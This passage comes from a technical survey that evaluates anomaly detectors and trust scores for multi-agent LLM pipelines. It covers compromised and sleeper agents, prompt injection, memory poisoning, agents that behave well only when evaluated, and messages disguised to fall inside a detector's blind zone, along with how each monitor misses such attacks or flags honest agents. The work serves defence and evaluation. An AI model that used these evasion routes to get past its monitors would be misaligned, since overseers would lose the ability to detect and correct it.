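Most tests used four agents and 100 questions from each dataset, and were repeated three times. With one compromised agent, GPT-4o teams answered 81.5% of MMLU questions correctly with GUARDIAN and 70.2% in an ordinary debate. DyLAN, which selects agents during the task and stops when they agree, reached 80.1% without an anomaly detector. GUARDIAN's advantage over DyLAN was larger with GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH, where GUARDIAN scored 52.2% and DyLAN scored 43.6%.

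On MATH without an attacker, using earlier rounds helped teams of four agents but hurt teams of seven. GUARDIAN, which uses them, fell from 56.2% accuracy with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while a version that looked only at the current round improved from 49.3% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as consistent across team sizes.

They report no AUROC or false-alarm rate. Their "anomaly detection rate" measures how often the agent removed in each round was anomalous, with more weight on early rounds, so it is closer to precision than to a catch rate. It was 72% to 93% on the four datasets when one agent was compromised. Removing one of the four agents at random would be right 25% of the time in the first round.

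The software also seems to remove agents when there is no attacker. On one dataset, teams made exactly nine model calls per question with or without a compromised agent, as expected if four agents spoke in the first round, three in the second and two in the third.

### False alarms that the tests hide

BlindGuard and XG-Guard have a similar problem. In the main tests, exactly three agents were compromised, and each system flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Every miss therefore produced a false alarm. Miao and colleagues don't state the size of the teams in their main tests, but in a team of eight, flagging two compromised agents and one honest one would give a miss rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If no agents were compromised, the same rule would isolate three of the eight honest agents.

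Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on clean questions. On one set, accuracy was 90.0% without a defence and 88.3% to 90.0% with BlindGuard. On another, it was 100% either way. These percentages fit a test of 60 questions, which is too few to rule out a loss of several points. The small effect is probably due more to the setting than to the detector, because a team that votes on answers can still reach the right one after losing three honest members, while a pipeline can't after losing its only researcher.

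They also tried flagging every agent that scored above a fixed threshold, which would suit a company that doesn't know how many agents are compromised. In most cases the misbehaviour rates were similar to those under the rule of three, but in star-shaped teams attacked through memory the rate was 15.7%, compared with 9.3%. They don't report a false-alarm rate for the fixed threshold, where it would be most useful.

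The misbehaviour rate can fall even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one star-shaped team, where all messages passed through a central agent, BlindGuard wrongly flagged that agent. Cutting the central agent's links still stopped the attack from spreading, because the compromised agent could no longer reach any others. A rule that cut those links at random times would have had the same benefit in that run.

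Detectors can flag honest agents for reasoning differently from the rest of the team. On a probability question, BlindGuard flagged honest agents that used an unusual format or added their own assumptions. It missed compromised agents that stayed on topic and added sensible-sounding caveats. Such false alarms are particularly harmful when a company uses several agents to get independent opinions.

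### Detectors that read execution logs

An execution log records what agents wrote and what they did, including which tools they called and in what order. If the researcher reports a figure without opening the filing, the message may look normal, but the log will look unusual. If it opens the filing but copies the wrong number, the log will probably look normal too.

*TraceAegis* (2025) uses the logs of normal runs to group steps that regularly occur together and derive rules about the order of those steps and the conditions for each. It then flags any run that breaks a rule. This resembles the fixed rules discussed earlier, except that the software derives the rules from examples. An unusual but legitimate way of doing the task can therefore break a rule because it was missing from those examples.

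A high score on a test set would not show how well such a detector works in use. Suppose a detector catches every compromised run and flags 8% of clean ones. If half the runs in the test set are compromised, its F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate, is 0.96. At a company with 2,500 runs a day, 10 of them compromised, the same detector would raise about 199 false alarms a day and its F1 score would be 0.09.

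*SentinelAgent* (2025) replaces the learned profile with an overseer, a language model that reads a graph of the team's actions and messages. The overseer can examine a single agent, an exchange between two agents or a whole path through the graph, and it can explain in words why it flagged something. The evaluation consisted of two case studies, on an email assistant and Magentic-One. These can show that the overseer recognises certain problems, but they don't measure its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

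### When the normal pattern changes

A detector trained on normal behaviour learns how particular models behave with particular instructions on particular tasks. Baseline drift occurs when the pipeline changes and what the detector learned no longer matches normal behaviour. For example, if the company gives the researcher a new model that writes longer answers, the researcher's embeddings shift even though its work is as good as before. A new prompt can also change the format, and a new task can change which tools the agents call.

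A modest shift in scores can cause many false alarms. Suppose suspicion scores for good outputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the highest 5%. If an update moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 26% of good outputs. The false-alarm rate of Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector also rose steeply when agents used unfamiliar tools.

A provider may replace the model without the company knowing. Pan and colleagues warn that this could make both the team of agents and the detector unstable, and they leave automatic detection of such changes to future work.

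Comparing agents with their current colleagues gives some protection. If all five researchers move to the new model together, they should still resemble one another, and XG-Guard's theme moves with them. This protection fails if the company updates only one, because the updated agent will stand out even if it gives the best answers.

A rule that always flags three agents also hides drift, because the number of alarms stays at three even when more of the flagged agents are honest. With a fixed threshold, a sudden rise in alarms would at least reveal the problem.

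The evidence on whether a detector still works when the agents' model changes is mixed. G-Safeguard trained its detector only on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. For attacks through memory, the detector identified attackers among Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents at least as well as among GPT-4o-mini agents, but it did worse with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These tests changed the whole team's model at once, so they don't show what happens when a company updates one agent.

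Developers can collect new clean runs and set the threshold again after each change, but if they edit the prompts every week, they may never collect enough runs between edits for a low false-alarm rate.

### From question-answering teams to working pipelines

In most of these experiments, several agents answer the same question and compare their answers, but the agents in the Boeing pipeline have different jobs. The researcher lists figures and the writer produces several paragraphs of prose, so their outputs would differ on every good run. A detector could learn that this difference is normal, but it would then be comparing the researcher's output with the researcher's earlier output. If the researcher gave a false figure in the usual format, the detector would have no correct figure from another agent to compare it with.

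In the test closest to a pipeline, Wang and colleagues gave agents different roles. G-Safeguard still recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy, which is encouraging, but the agents were answering CSQA and MMLU questions, not passing unfinished work down a chain. In this literature, a "chain" usually means that agents discussing one question receive messages only from their neighbours.

The attacks were also unusually common and often conspicuous. Three compromised agents in a team of eight is a base rate of 37.5%, compared with 0.1% of handoffs in the worked example. Many attackers had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, which probably made them more persistent than an agent making an honest mistake and more obvious than a careful attacker. The models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, were old by 2026, and newer agents may resist persuasion better or argue for a wrong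 answer more convincingly.

Competing methods faced the same questions and attacks, so the experiments are better evidence of the detectors' relative strengths than of their absolute performance. A detector trained on one kind of attack would probably do worse on another in a pipeline too. It is much less safe to assume that a detector in a pipeline would also reach an AUROC of 0.99 or reduce misbehaviour from 46% to 10%.

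The delay from running such a detector is unlikely to be an obstacle. BlindGuard increased the average time for three rounds by about two seconds, from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes. The approach fits best at a stage where several agents do the same job, such as five researchers reading one filing, because the detector can compare them with each other and a false alarm does less damage. That setup requires four more researchers than having one agent read the filing.

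## Trust scores: formal models and trials

A pipeline with only one researcher agent has no other researcher to compare it with. A trust score based on the agent's own record can still help decide how far to rely on a cost figure and when to isolate the agent.

### The Beta formula

The classic formula comes from the Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002:

trust score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

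Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad handoffs in the agent's record. A new agent starts at 1/2. One good handoff raises its score to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the researcher has a fixed but unknown probability p of producing a good output, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After g good and b bad handoffs, the likelihood of each value is proportional to p^g × (1 − p)^b. This curve is a Beta distribution, and its mean is the trust score, which is the probability that the next output will be good if the assumptions hold. Treating all values of p as equally likely at first has the same effect as starting every agent with one imaginary good handoff and one imaginary bad one.

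The score does not show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with a single good handoff scores 2/3, and so does one with 199 good handoffs and 99 bad ones. The Beta distribution is much narrower for the second agent, so a careful company would record the distribution's width as well as its mean.

The score also depends on the checks that supply the counts. In the example of 10,000 handoffs, the checkpoint flags 84.1% of compromised outputs and 7.3% of good ones. Over a long record, an honest researcher's score would settle near 0.93, and that of a researcher whose outputs are all compromised near 0.16. A researcher that compromises one output in ten would settle near 0.85, which is much harder to tell from an honest one. If the checkpoint can't recognise the false Boeing figure, it records a good handoff and the compromised researcher's score goes up.

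### Forgetting old evidence

The formula assumes that an agent's reliability never changes. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) quotes the original description of the Beta system, which requires behaviour to be "representable by a fixed probability distribution, invariantly in time". A researcher agent compromised after months of good work breaks this assumption. If it produces ten bad handoffs after 200 good ones, its score falls only from 0.995 to 0.948. The score would take 200 bad handoffs to fall to 0.5.

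The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. Before adding each new handoff, the software multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9. A handoff then counts for 0.9 after one more handoff, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. An agent's two counts add up to at most 10, because the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... converges to 10. An agent with a long and perfect record therefore scores 11/12, or 0.917.

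| | No forgetting, after 200 good | Factor 0.99, long good record | Factor 0.9, long good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any bad handoff | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.917 |
| After 3 bad in a row | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.691 |
| After 10 bad in a row | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.374 |

With a factor of 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad handoffs, but three false alarms in a row also lower an honest agent's score from 0.917 to 0.691. At a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, the chance that any three consecutive good outputs all raise alarms is about 1 in 2,600, if the errors are independent. A researcher agent that handles 2,500 runs a day would have such a streak about once a day, and more often if the alarms had a common cause, such as a new output format.

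Forgetting also does little against an agent that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose the researcher agent compromises every fifth output and the checkpoint catches each compromised one. With a factor of 0.9, its score moves between 0.71 and 0.78, so it never falls as low as the score of the honest agent with three false flags. Any threshold that isolates the researcher would therefore isolate the honest agent too. As with single outputs, the best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

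### Scores from other agents' reports

The Beta formula can use one checkpoint's observations. But on an open platform, where companies hire agents from strangers, a buyer may have no observations of its own for an agent and have to rely on other participants' ratings, some of which may be dishonest.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, weights each rating by the trust score of the participant that gave it. Because the scores depend on each other, EigenTrust repeats the calculation until they settle. Suppose agents A and B each give 90% of their trust to each other and 10% to C, while C divides its trust equally between A and B. All three start with a score of 1/3. After one round, C's score is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.067, and A and B each have 0.467. With further rounds, the scores converge on 0.455 for A and B and 0.091 for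 C, so C's ratings carry little weight. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) notes that PageRank ranks web pages with the same kind of calculation.

An attacker can manipulate trust scores by registering many identities that rate one another highly, which is called a Sybil attack. Xia and Wang cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman (2005) that a reputation formula cannot be immune to this attack if it treats all participants symmetrically. The threat is smaller inside a company's own pipeline because the company decides which agents exist.

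Ratings from other agents have a more basic problem in the Boeing pipeline, because the analyst, writer and reviewer never see the filing and can't tell whether the researcher's figure is right. They would probably rate the researcher highly for a clear, well-formatted table. Xia and Wang point out that if software can verify an outcome directly, the outcome's value as evidence doesn't depend on who reports it. A check against the filing would give the researcher a much more useful record than the other agents' ratings would.

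### Removing agents with bad records

A-Trust, the attention-based message scanner, also keeps a record for each agent. He et al. tested a rule that removes an agent if the scanner flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries.

The rule found every attacked agent in all 48 combinations of task, team shape and attack, and removed no agent in clean runs. It also found the attacked agent in every test on MetaGPT, a software-development team whose agents have different roles, such as architect and engineer. MetaGPT is closer to a working pipeline than the question-answering teams, but He and colleagues tested only one attack on it, AiTM.

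In the chain of agents working on MATH, AiTM's success rate was 18.4% with message filtering alone and 1.0% after the rule was added. AutoTransform's rate fell only from 54.2% to 52.8%. It could not have fallen much further, because the protected team got about half the problems wrong even without an attack.

AiTM alters an honest agent's messages on their way to other agents, so the rule removes that agent rather than the attacker. This stops the attack on those messages, but the attacker could then target another agent. A digital signature would expose the tampering without removing an honest agent from the team.

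The perfect detection rate also needs explaining, because the scanner flagged fewer than 80% of malicious messages in several settings. If each agent sends one message per query, an agent exceeds the limit when at least 17 of the 20 messages in a window are flagged. At the scanner's lowest catch rate, 77.1%, an agent that sends only malicious messages would exceed the limit in about 30% of windows, if errors are independent. But the rule can check a new window after every query, so over hundreds of queries at least one window is very likely to exceed the limit.

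An agent that is compromised only part of the time would usually not trigger the rule. If half its messages are malicious and the scanner has the rates from the MATH chain, the chance of at least 17 flags in a 20-message window is about 1 in 2,900. Even with a perfect scanner, an agent with 16 malicious messages in every 20 would never trigger the rule.

He and colleagues discuss attackers who behave well at first to build up trust, but do not test any. They argue that the record would expose even a short burst of malicious messages. With these settings, however, the record could not expose a burst of fewer than 17 messages, so the message filter would have to stop it alone. At a catch rate of 84.1%, the filter would let about 3 of the first 20 malicious messages reach other agents.

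The same high limit protects honest agents. If the false-alarm rate is 7.3% and errors are independent, the chance of 17 false flags in 20 is negligible. The clean tests do not establish this protection for real pipelines, because they covered at most 56 agents (four sets of tasks, each with teams of four, four and six), all running on the same model.

### Credibility when most agents are adversaries

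Removing an agent also discards any useful answers it would have given. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system that keeps every agent and weights its answers by a credibility score. In the main tests, five agents answer a question and a coordinator model combines their answers using these scores, which all start at the same value, such as 0.5.

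After each question, a separate judge model makes two assessments. It gives the team's final answer a reward between −1 (misleading) and 1 (good), and it estimates from the conversation how much each agent contributed to that answer. The software then updates each agent's credibility:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

Under this formula, an agent that contributed heavily to a wrong answer should lose the most credibility, but the paper's worked examples do not quite follow it. In one, the team's answer was wrong and the reward was −1, but the credibility of an agent with a 15% contribution rose from 0.4593 to 0.4617. The printed numbers fit a version that first subtracts an equal share (20% in a team of five) from each contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1. In that version, agents gain credibility when they contribute less than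 average to a wrong answer.

Scores change slowly at that rate. The largest change in the examples is about 2%, and an agent that lost 2% on every question would take about 34 questions to lose half its credibility.

Ebrahimi and colleagues usually made three of the five agents adversaries, instructing them to introduce subtle errors. A majority vote cannot detect that the majority is wrong, but an outside judge can reward the minority. With small Llama agents arranged in a chain, accuracy on GSM8K was 43% when the coordinator was given credibility scores and 23% when the same coordinator was not. With randomly connected Qwen agents, the accuracies were 75.5% and 65%, respectively.

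The paper claims gains of 6 to 30 percentage points for every model and benchmark, but the results in its table range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, accuracy was impressively stable, at about 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were adversaries, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. However, the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

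Ordinary majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even with three adversaries. The adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer after talking to honest agents, which a real attacker might not do. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suspect that the judge made mistakes when it assigned contributions to long chains of reasoning.

The system depends heavily on that judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reportedly reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that did not work, despite having a reference solution and tests. In a sample of 50 tasks, the credibility-weighted team solved 16% when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion.

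For tasks with no communication between agents, the researchers replaced the judge's estimate of contributions with Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding its answer to every possible group of the other answers. This method is fairer, but the computation grows quickly with team size because the software has to evaluate every group. In this setting, credibility scores increased the share of fully correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points on the three tests where there were any fully correct answers.

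Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to supply reliable feedback might do better by answering the question itself. A similar doubt applies to the Boeing pipeline, where the judge needs the filing to tell whether the researcher's figure deserves a reward, but with the filing it can correct the figure immediately. Scores would be more useful if the company could check figures against the filing only occasionally and wanted to know which agents to check more often.

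### DynaTrust and sleeper agents

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a trust score for sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger makes them malicious. Their system inspects every instruction that one agent sends to another:

1. A small model screens the instruction. If the instruction is clearly benign, the system delivers it.
2. Otherwise, a jury of other agents votes on whether it is harmful. The system chooses jurors with relevant expertise and good trust scores, and weights each vote by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.
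3. The system updates the sender's Beta record, and a bad result counts for much more than a good one.
4. If the sender's trust score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all its links and puts a replica in its place.

The heavier penalty in step 3 makes an agent lose trust faster than it gains it. If one bad handoff counts as ten, an agent with 200 good handoffs falls from 0.995 to 0.948 after a single bad one, a drop that took ten in the plain formula. But the published update doesn't discount old evidence, so a long good record still protects an agent. At this penalty, the agent would need 47 bad handoffs to fall below 0.3. A much larger penalty would isolate it sooner, but would also isolate honest agents after fewer false flags.

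An agent whose trust score stays above 0.3 can recover through good behaviour. Below that level, the system replaces the agent with a replica that takes over its role and links but not its memory, and starts with a clean record. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm, since the team loses only what the honest agent remembered. Replacement also removes a compromise in the memory, such as a planted instruction. However, a compromise in the underlying model or role instructions could pass to the replica, which would begin with full trust.

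Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of programming agents in four frameworks, with five models in each. They mixed ordinary programming tasks with triggers for malicious behaviour at a ratio of five to one.

| | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

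The first column leaves out attacks that the models refused without help. DynaTrust's detection rate was 2.4 points lower than that of immediate isolation, but its false-alarm rate was only about one-seventh as high. This is a good trade-off in most settings, but when attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false. If 1 task in 1,000 were malicious, precision would be about 4%, compared with 0.6% for immediate isolation.

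The most direct evidence for keeping a record comes from a version of DynaTrust without trust updates. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, it blocked 80.2% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of benign tasks. The full system blocked 92.3% and flagged 2.4%, so the record reduced misses and false alarms at once. (These averages differ slightly from those in the paper's summary.)

In a case study of 100 turns, 20 of them attacks, the trust score of the compromised programmer agent fell sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. The system isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. Before then, the system could still block individual instructions, but an attack that the auditor and jury failed to recognise would have got through and improved the agent's record.

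Li and colleagues also compared DynaTrust with AgentShield, an auditing framework that Kaixiang Wang and colleagues published in 2025. AgentShield blocked 48.7% of attacks on average. Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield is an unrelated system that uses fake tools and credentials, so the 48.7% figure does not measure how well decoys work.

The attacks came from patterns in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, and such requests are easier to recognise than a plausible wrong number. The jury also has to be mostly honest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that compromised agents that dominated one area of expertise could vote to approve one another's instructions.

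### Whether agents act on the scores

Both DynaTrust and the A-Trust rule apply trust scores through software. A simpler design would put the scores, or the raw history, into each agent's prompt and let the agent decide how to use them.

LLMs can often identify the most reliable of several peers from a history of interactions with them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested this with four peers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, stronger models such as DeepSeek V3.2 stayed above 85%, but two small Qwen models reached only 40% to 52.5%.

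Knowing whom to trust does not guarantee better decisions. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents negotiating a series of projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents counted good observations about one another and bad ones, such as an unexplained withdrawal of support. Software turned these counts into Beta scores, using a uniform prior and a forgetting factor.

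The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, and the Beta scores reliably indicated it in every condition. Giving the agents the scores did not significantly improve outcomes on its own, but when the instructions also explained how to use them, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Negotiations differ considerably from pipelines, but an analyst agent could also notice the researcher's low score and still use the researcher's figure. A fixed rule at the checkpoint, such as holding every figure from an agent below a certain score, would avoid relying on the analyst's judgement.

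### One score for several skills

A single trust score can mislead when an agent is good at some tasks and poor at others. For example, a research agent might extract figures from annual reports almost perfectly but often misread press releases. If most of its work involves annual reports, its high overall score will hide the weakness.

Xia and Wang looked for differences in skill among 14 agents, using their published results on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The agents combined various models with various planning methods. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each of seven skills gave 0.784.

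That gain of 0.041 is probably too high. The same runs were used to choose the best agent for each skill and to measure how well it did, so lucky results raise the measured gain, and it can't be negative. In three smaller subsets, with 9 to 12 runs per agent and skill, the gain was 0.059 to 0.089. On a harder test with about 48 runs per agent and skill, it was only 0.010. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to how closely performance on one skill tracks performance on another. Luck would produce much the same pattern, because its effect shrinks as the number of runs grows.

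Separate scores also have less evidence for each skill. Xia and Wang borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. Suppose an agent has an average score of 0.5 on two phone tasks and 0.9 on 24 note-taking tasks. If each note-taking task counts for a tenth of a phone task, the agent's estimated phone skill is (2 × 0.5 + 2.4 × 0.9) / (2 + 2.4), or 0.72. In simulations with very different agents and only one run per skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall from the best available agent by about 40%, from 0.176 to 0.107. It made no difference when there was plenty of evidence, and it made results worse when Xia and Wang wrongly assumed that skills were related.

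Borrowing also creates a weakness. An agent that has never attempted a phone task has only borrowed evidence, so its estimated phone skill equals its note-taking score, however little weight borrowed evidence gets and however few note-taking tasks the agent has done. When Xia and Wang added an agent with perfect results in note-taking and no ability with phones, the system sent it the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single successful note-taking task was enough to cause this. Verifying the agent's record would not have helped, because the record was genuine.

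Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct experience of a skill reduced the shortfall to zero again, although Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can get around this with some effort. The imaginary handoffs in the Beta formula would also weaken the attack, because a single success borrowed at a weight of one tenth would then give a score of (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 2), or 0.52, instead of a perfect score.

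In a pipeline with fixed roles, each score already covers a fairly narrow job. Splitting the researcher's score by document type makes sense if the researcher handles enough documents of each type and a check shows that its error rates differ between types.

### Agents without a stable identity

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is the wrong tool for LLM agents altogether, an objection that also applies to skill-specific scores. A reputation belongs to a name, such as an account or a network address, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, tools and memory. An operator can replace any of these while the name and score stay the same, so the researcher's 200 good handoffs may have come from a model it no longer uses.

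The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have long struggled to decide who is responsible for what in such cases, and Hu and colleagues think the problem is harder for LLM agents, which lack even a shared body. Anyone can copy an agent with a good record, or discard one with a bad record and start again.

They also stress that reputation among people works partly as a deterrent. Sellers, for example, behave well because bad reviews cost them money. An LLM's weights do not change while it runs, and its operator can wipe its memory, so a low score may not change its behavior.

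Whether a trust score deters an agent matters less at a checkpoint, because a company can use the score purely as a forecast, as an engineer uses a machine's failure record. Hu and colleagues argue that the score also forecasts poorly, because providers update models without notice and some agents may behave well only when they seem to be under evaluation. This is a serious problem when a stranger operates the agent, but less serious when a company chooses its own models and writes its own prompts. Hu and colleagues accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, worked when identities persisted, configurations were stable and there was no manipulation.

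Another reply is to hold the operator responsible and assign the score to them. Hu and colleagues agree that this can work when an agent has an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents through long chains and, eventually, as some agents run without an operator. The company with the Boeing pipeline is far from that point, though it may use an outside agent that relies on other agents unknown to the company.

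The most practical answer, which Hu and colleagues recommend, is to tie the agent's identity to its configuration. The system could compute a digest of the model version, prompt, tool permissions and memory, attach the agent's record to that digest, and reset the score when any of them changes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent that starts again at 0.5 needs only 20 good handoffs to reach 0.91. The researcher agent in a company with 2,500 runs a day would reach that score in about 12 minutes, but a specialist agent that runs once a week would need months.

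Hu and colleagues do not specify how large a configuration change should trigger a reset. If the configuration includes memory, an agent that remembers each task would be reset after every handoff and never build up a record. Leaving memory out could let someone plant an instruction there without triggering a reset. The digest would also miss an unannounced change of model under the same version name.

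Resetting the score also erases bad records. An operator whose agent had fallen to 0.37 could change one word of the prompt and bring the score back to 0.5. Starting every new configuration at a low score would remove that incentive, but honest newcomers would have to earn trust before anyone relied on them. Within one company, this could mean checking the first few hundred outputs of a new configuration more closely, which is sensible after any update.

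None of these measures helps when a prompt injection takes over the researcher in the middle of a task. The researcher's approved model, prompt and tools stay the same, and its earlier work keeps its score high. That high score makes the attack more damaging if the checkpoint inspects trusted agents less often or the analyst gives their figures more weight.

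## Stress tests: disguised outputs and signals that fade downstream

Many attackers in the team experiments argued openly for a wrong answer, so their messages read differently from those of honest agents. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that a detector can do well in such tests just by recognising the attackers' style. They tested detectors on messages that resembled good work but steered the team towards a chosen wrong answer.

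The first measure was the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Conspicuous attackers were 0.236 from honest agents on average, while honest agents who disagreed with each other were 0.198 apart. In three sets of disguised messages, attackers were 0.156 to 0.205 from honest agents, and honest agents who disagreed were 0.152 to 0.239 apart. Distance alone could no longer distinguish a compromised agent in these sets from an honest one that disagreed.

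### What a detector must accept

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a detector of this kind must have a blind zone around good messages. Let s(h) be the score it gives to an embedding h, and suppose it accepts h when s(h) is at least 0. (High scores mean "good" here, unlike suspicion scores.) The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Every good message scores at least γ, which is called the margin.
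- The score has a slope of at most L, so moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d.

Now take any embedding h at a distance d from a good embedding z. Its score satisfies

s(h) ≥ s(z) − L × d ≥ γ − L × d

The right-hand side is at least 0 whenever d ≤ γ/L, so the detector must accept every message within γ/L of a good one, even harmful ones. For example, if good messages score at least γ = 2 and the slope is at most L = 4, it must accept every message within 0.5 of a good one.

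Training a detector against conspicuous attackers tends to produce a large margin, because nothing in the training data forces the boundary to lie close to the good messages. A large margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean the detector is good.

A company could shrink the zone by raising the acceptance threshold from 0 to a higher value t, which reduces the zone's guaranteed width to (γ − t)/L. The guarantee disappears once t exceeds γ, but at about that point the detector also starts to flag good messages. A steeper score shrinks the zone too, but a small change of wording can then change the verdict. In effect, the theorem expresses the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms as a distance.

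The theorem assumes that the detector accepts every good message by a positive margin, but real detectors flag some good messages. The argument still works around each accepted message separately, so a good message with a score of 2 has a blind zone of 2/L around it. The theorem doesn't show that a message inside the zone can do any harm.

A wrong number can do harm, and it may land in the zone without deliberate disguise. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the question closer to the right answer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. MiniLM-L6, a small and widely used model, scored 50.6% on the basic version of the test. The test measures whether the embedding captures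 the meaning of the number, not how far apart the two answers lie, but the results suggest that an embedding-based detector would be unlikely to flag $71.2 billion in place of $63.1 billion.

### Results on disguised messages

Zhang and colleagues compared their own method, which measures how confident each agent's model was in its words, with two embedding-based detectors. G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks, and GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error. The table gives accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, averaged over the three sets of disguised messages.

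| Agents' model | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0% | 58.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% | 70.0% |

With LLaMA agents, both detectors made the attack more damaging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detectors pruned honest messages or failed to remove the attacker. Pruning honest messages gives the attacker a larger share of the discussion.

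The other results are less one-sided than the paper's title implies. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, with datasets including MMLU and GSM8K, G-Safeguard did worse than no defence in three and better in six, though sometimes by less than a point. On GSM8K with Qwen agents, it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 89.3%. GUARDIAN did worse than no defence in seven of the nine combinations. The confidence method had the highest accuracy in all nine.

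Disguise also weakened the attacks. On MMLU with LLaMA agents and no defence, conspicuous attackers reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 21.4%, while disguised ones reduced it to 38.8%. G-Safeguard nearly doubled accuracy, to 42.4%, against the conspicuous attackers but added only half a point against the disguised ones.

The comparison favours the confidence method in one respect, because the attackers designed their messages to look normal to embedding-based detectors but not to a confidence check. An attacker who knew about that check might do much better against it.

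The paper reports no false-alarm rate. Its only measure of lost work is accuracy when there is no attack. With the confidence method, this ranged from 2 points lower to 7 points higher than with no defence. As in the BlindGuard tests, voting can hide false alarms that would hold up a pipeline.

### How the confidence method works

Entropy measures how evenly a language model spreads its probabilities over the tokens it could write next:

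H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, H is 0. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens, H is 0.69, and with ten equally likely tokens, H is 2.30.

Zhang and colleagues average only the highest token entropies in a message, because most tokens are predictable and would hide the few that aren't. Suppose a message has 400 tokens, 10 with an entropy of 1.5 and the rest with 0.05. The average over the whole message is 0.09, only slightly above the 0.05 of a message with no uncertain tokens. The average of the top 10 is 1.5. The method then converts this average into a confidence score that falls as entropy rises.

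The system can then block any message that scores below a threshold, or it can attach the score and instruct the receiving agent to give uncertain messages less weight. The second option works only if the receiving agent follows the instruction.

This score differs from the confidence an agent states in words, which is unreliable. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents reported more confidence as a debate went on, even when their answers were wrong.

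Computing the score requires the token probabilities from the model that wrote the message. Some providers return them, but a stranger operating an agent could report false ones. A message forged in transit has no genuine probabilities.

### Confident falsehoods

The method assumes that a model is uncertain when it writes a bad message, but often it is not. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a different conversational setting until some of the answers were wrong. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A checkpoint using that threshold would have delivered the 10% to 40% of wrong answers that were above it and blocked the many right answers that were below it.

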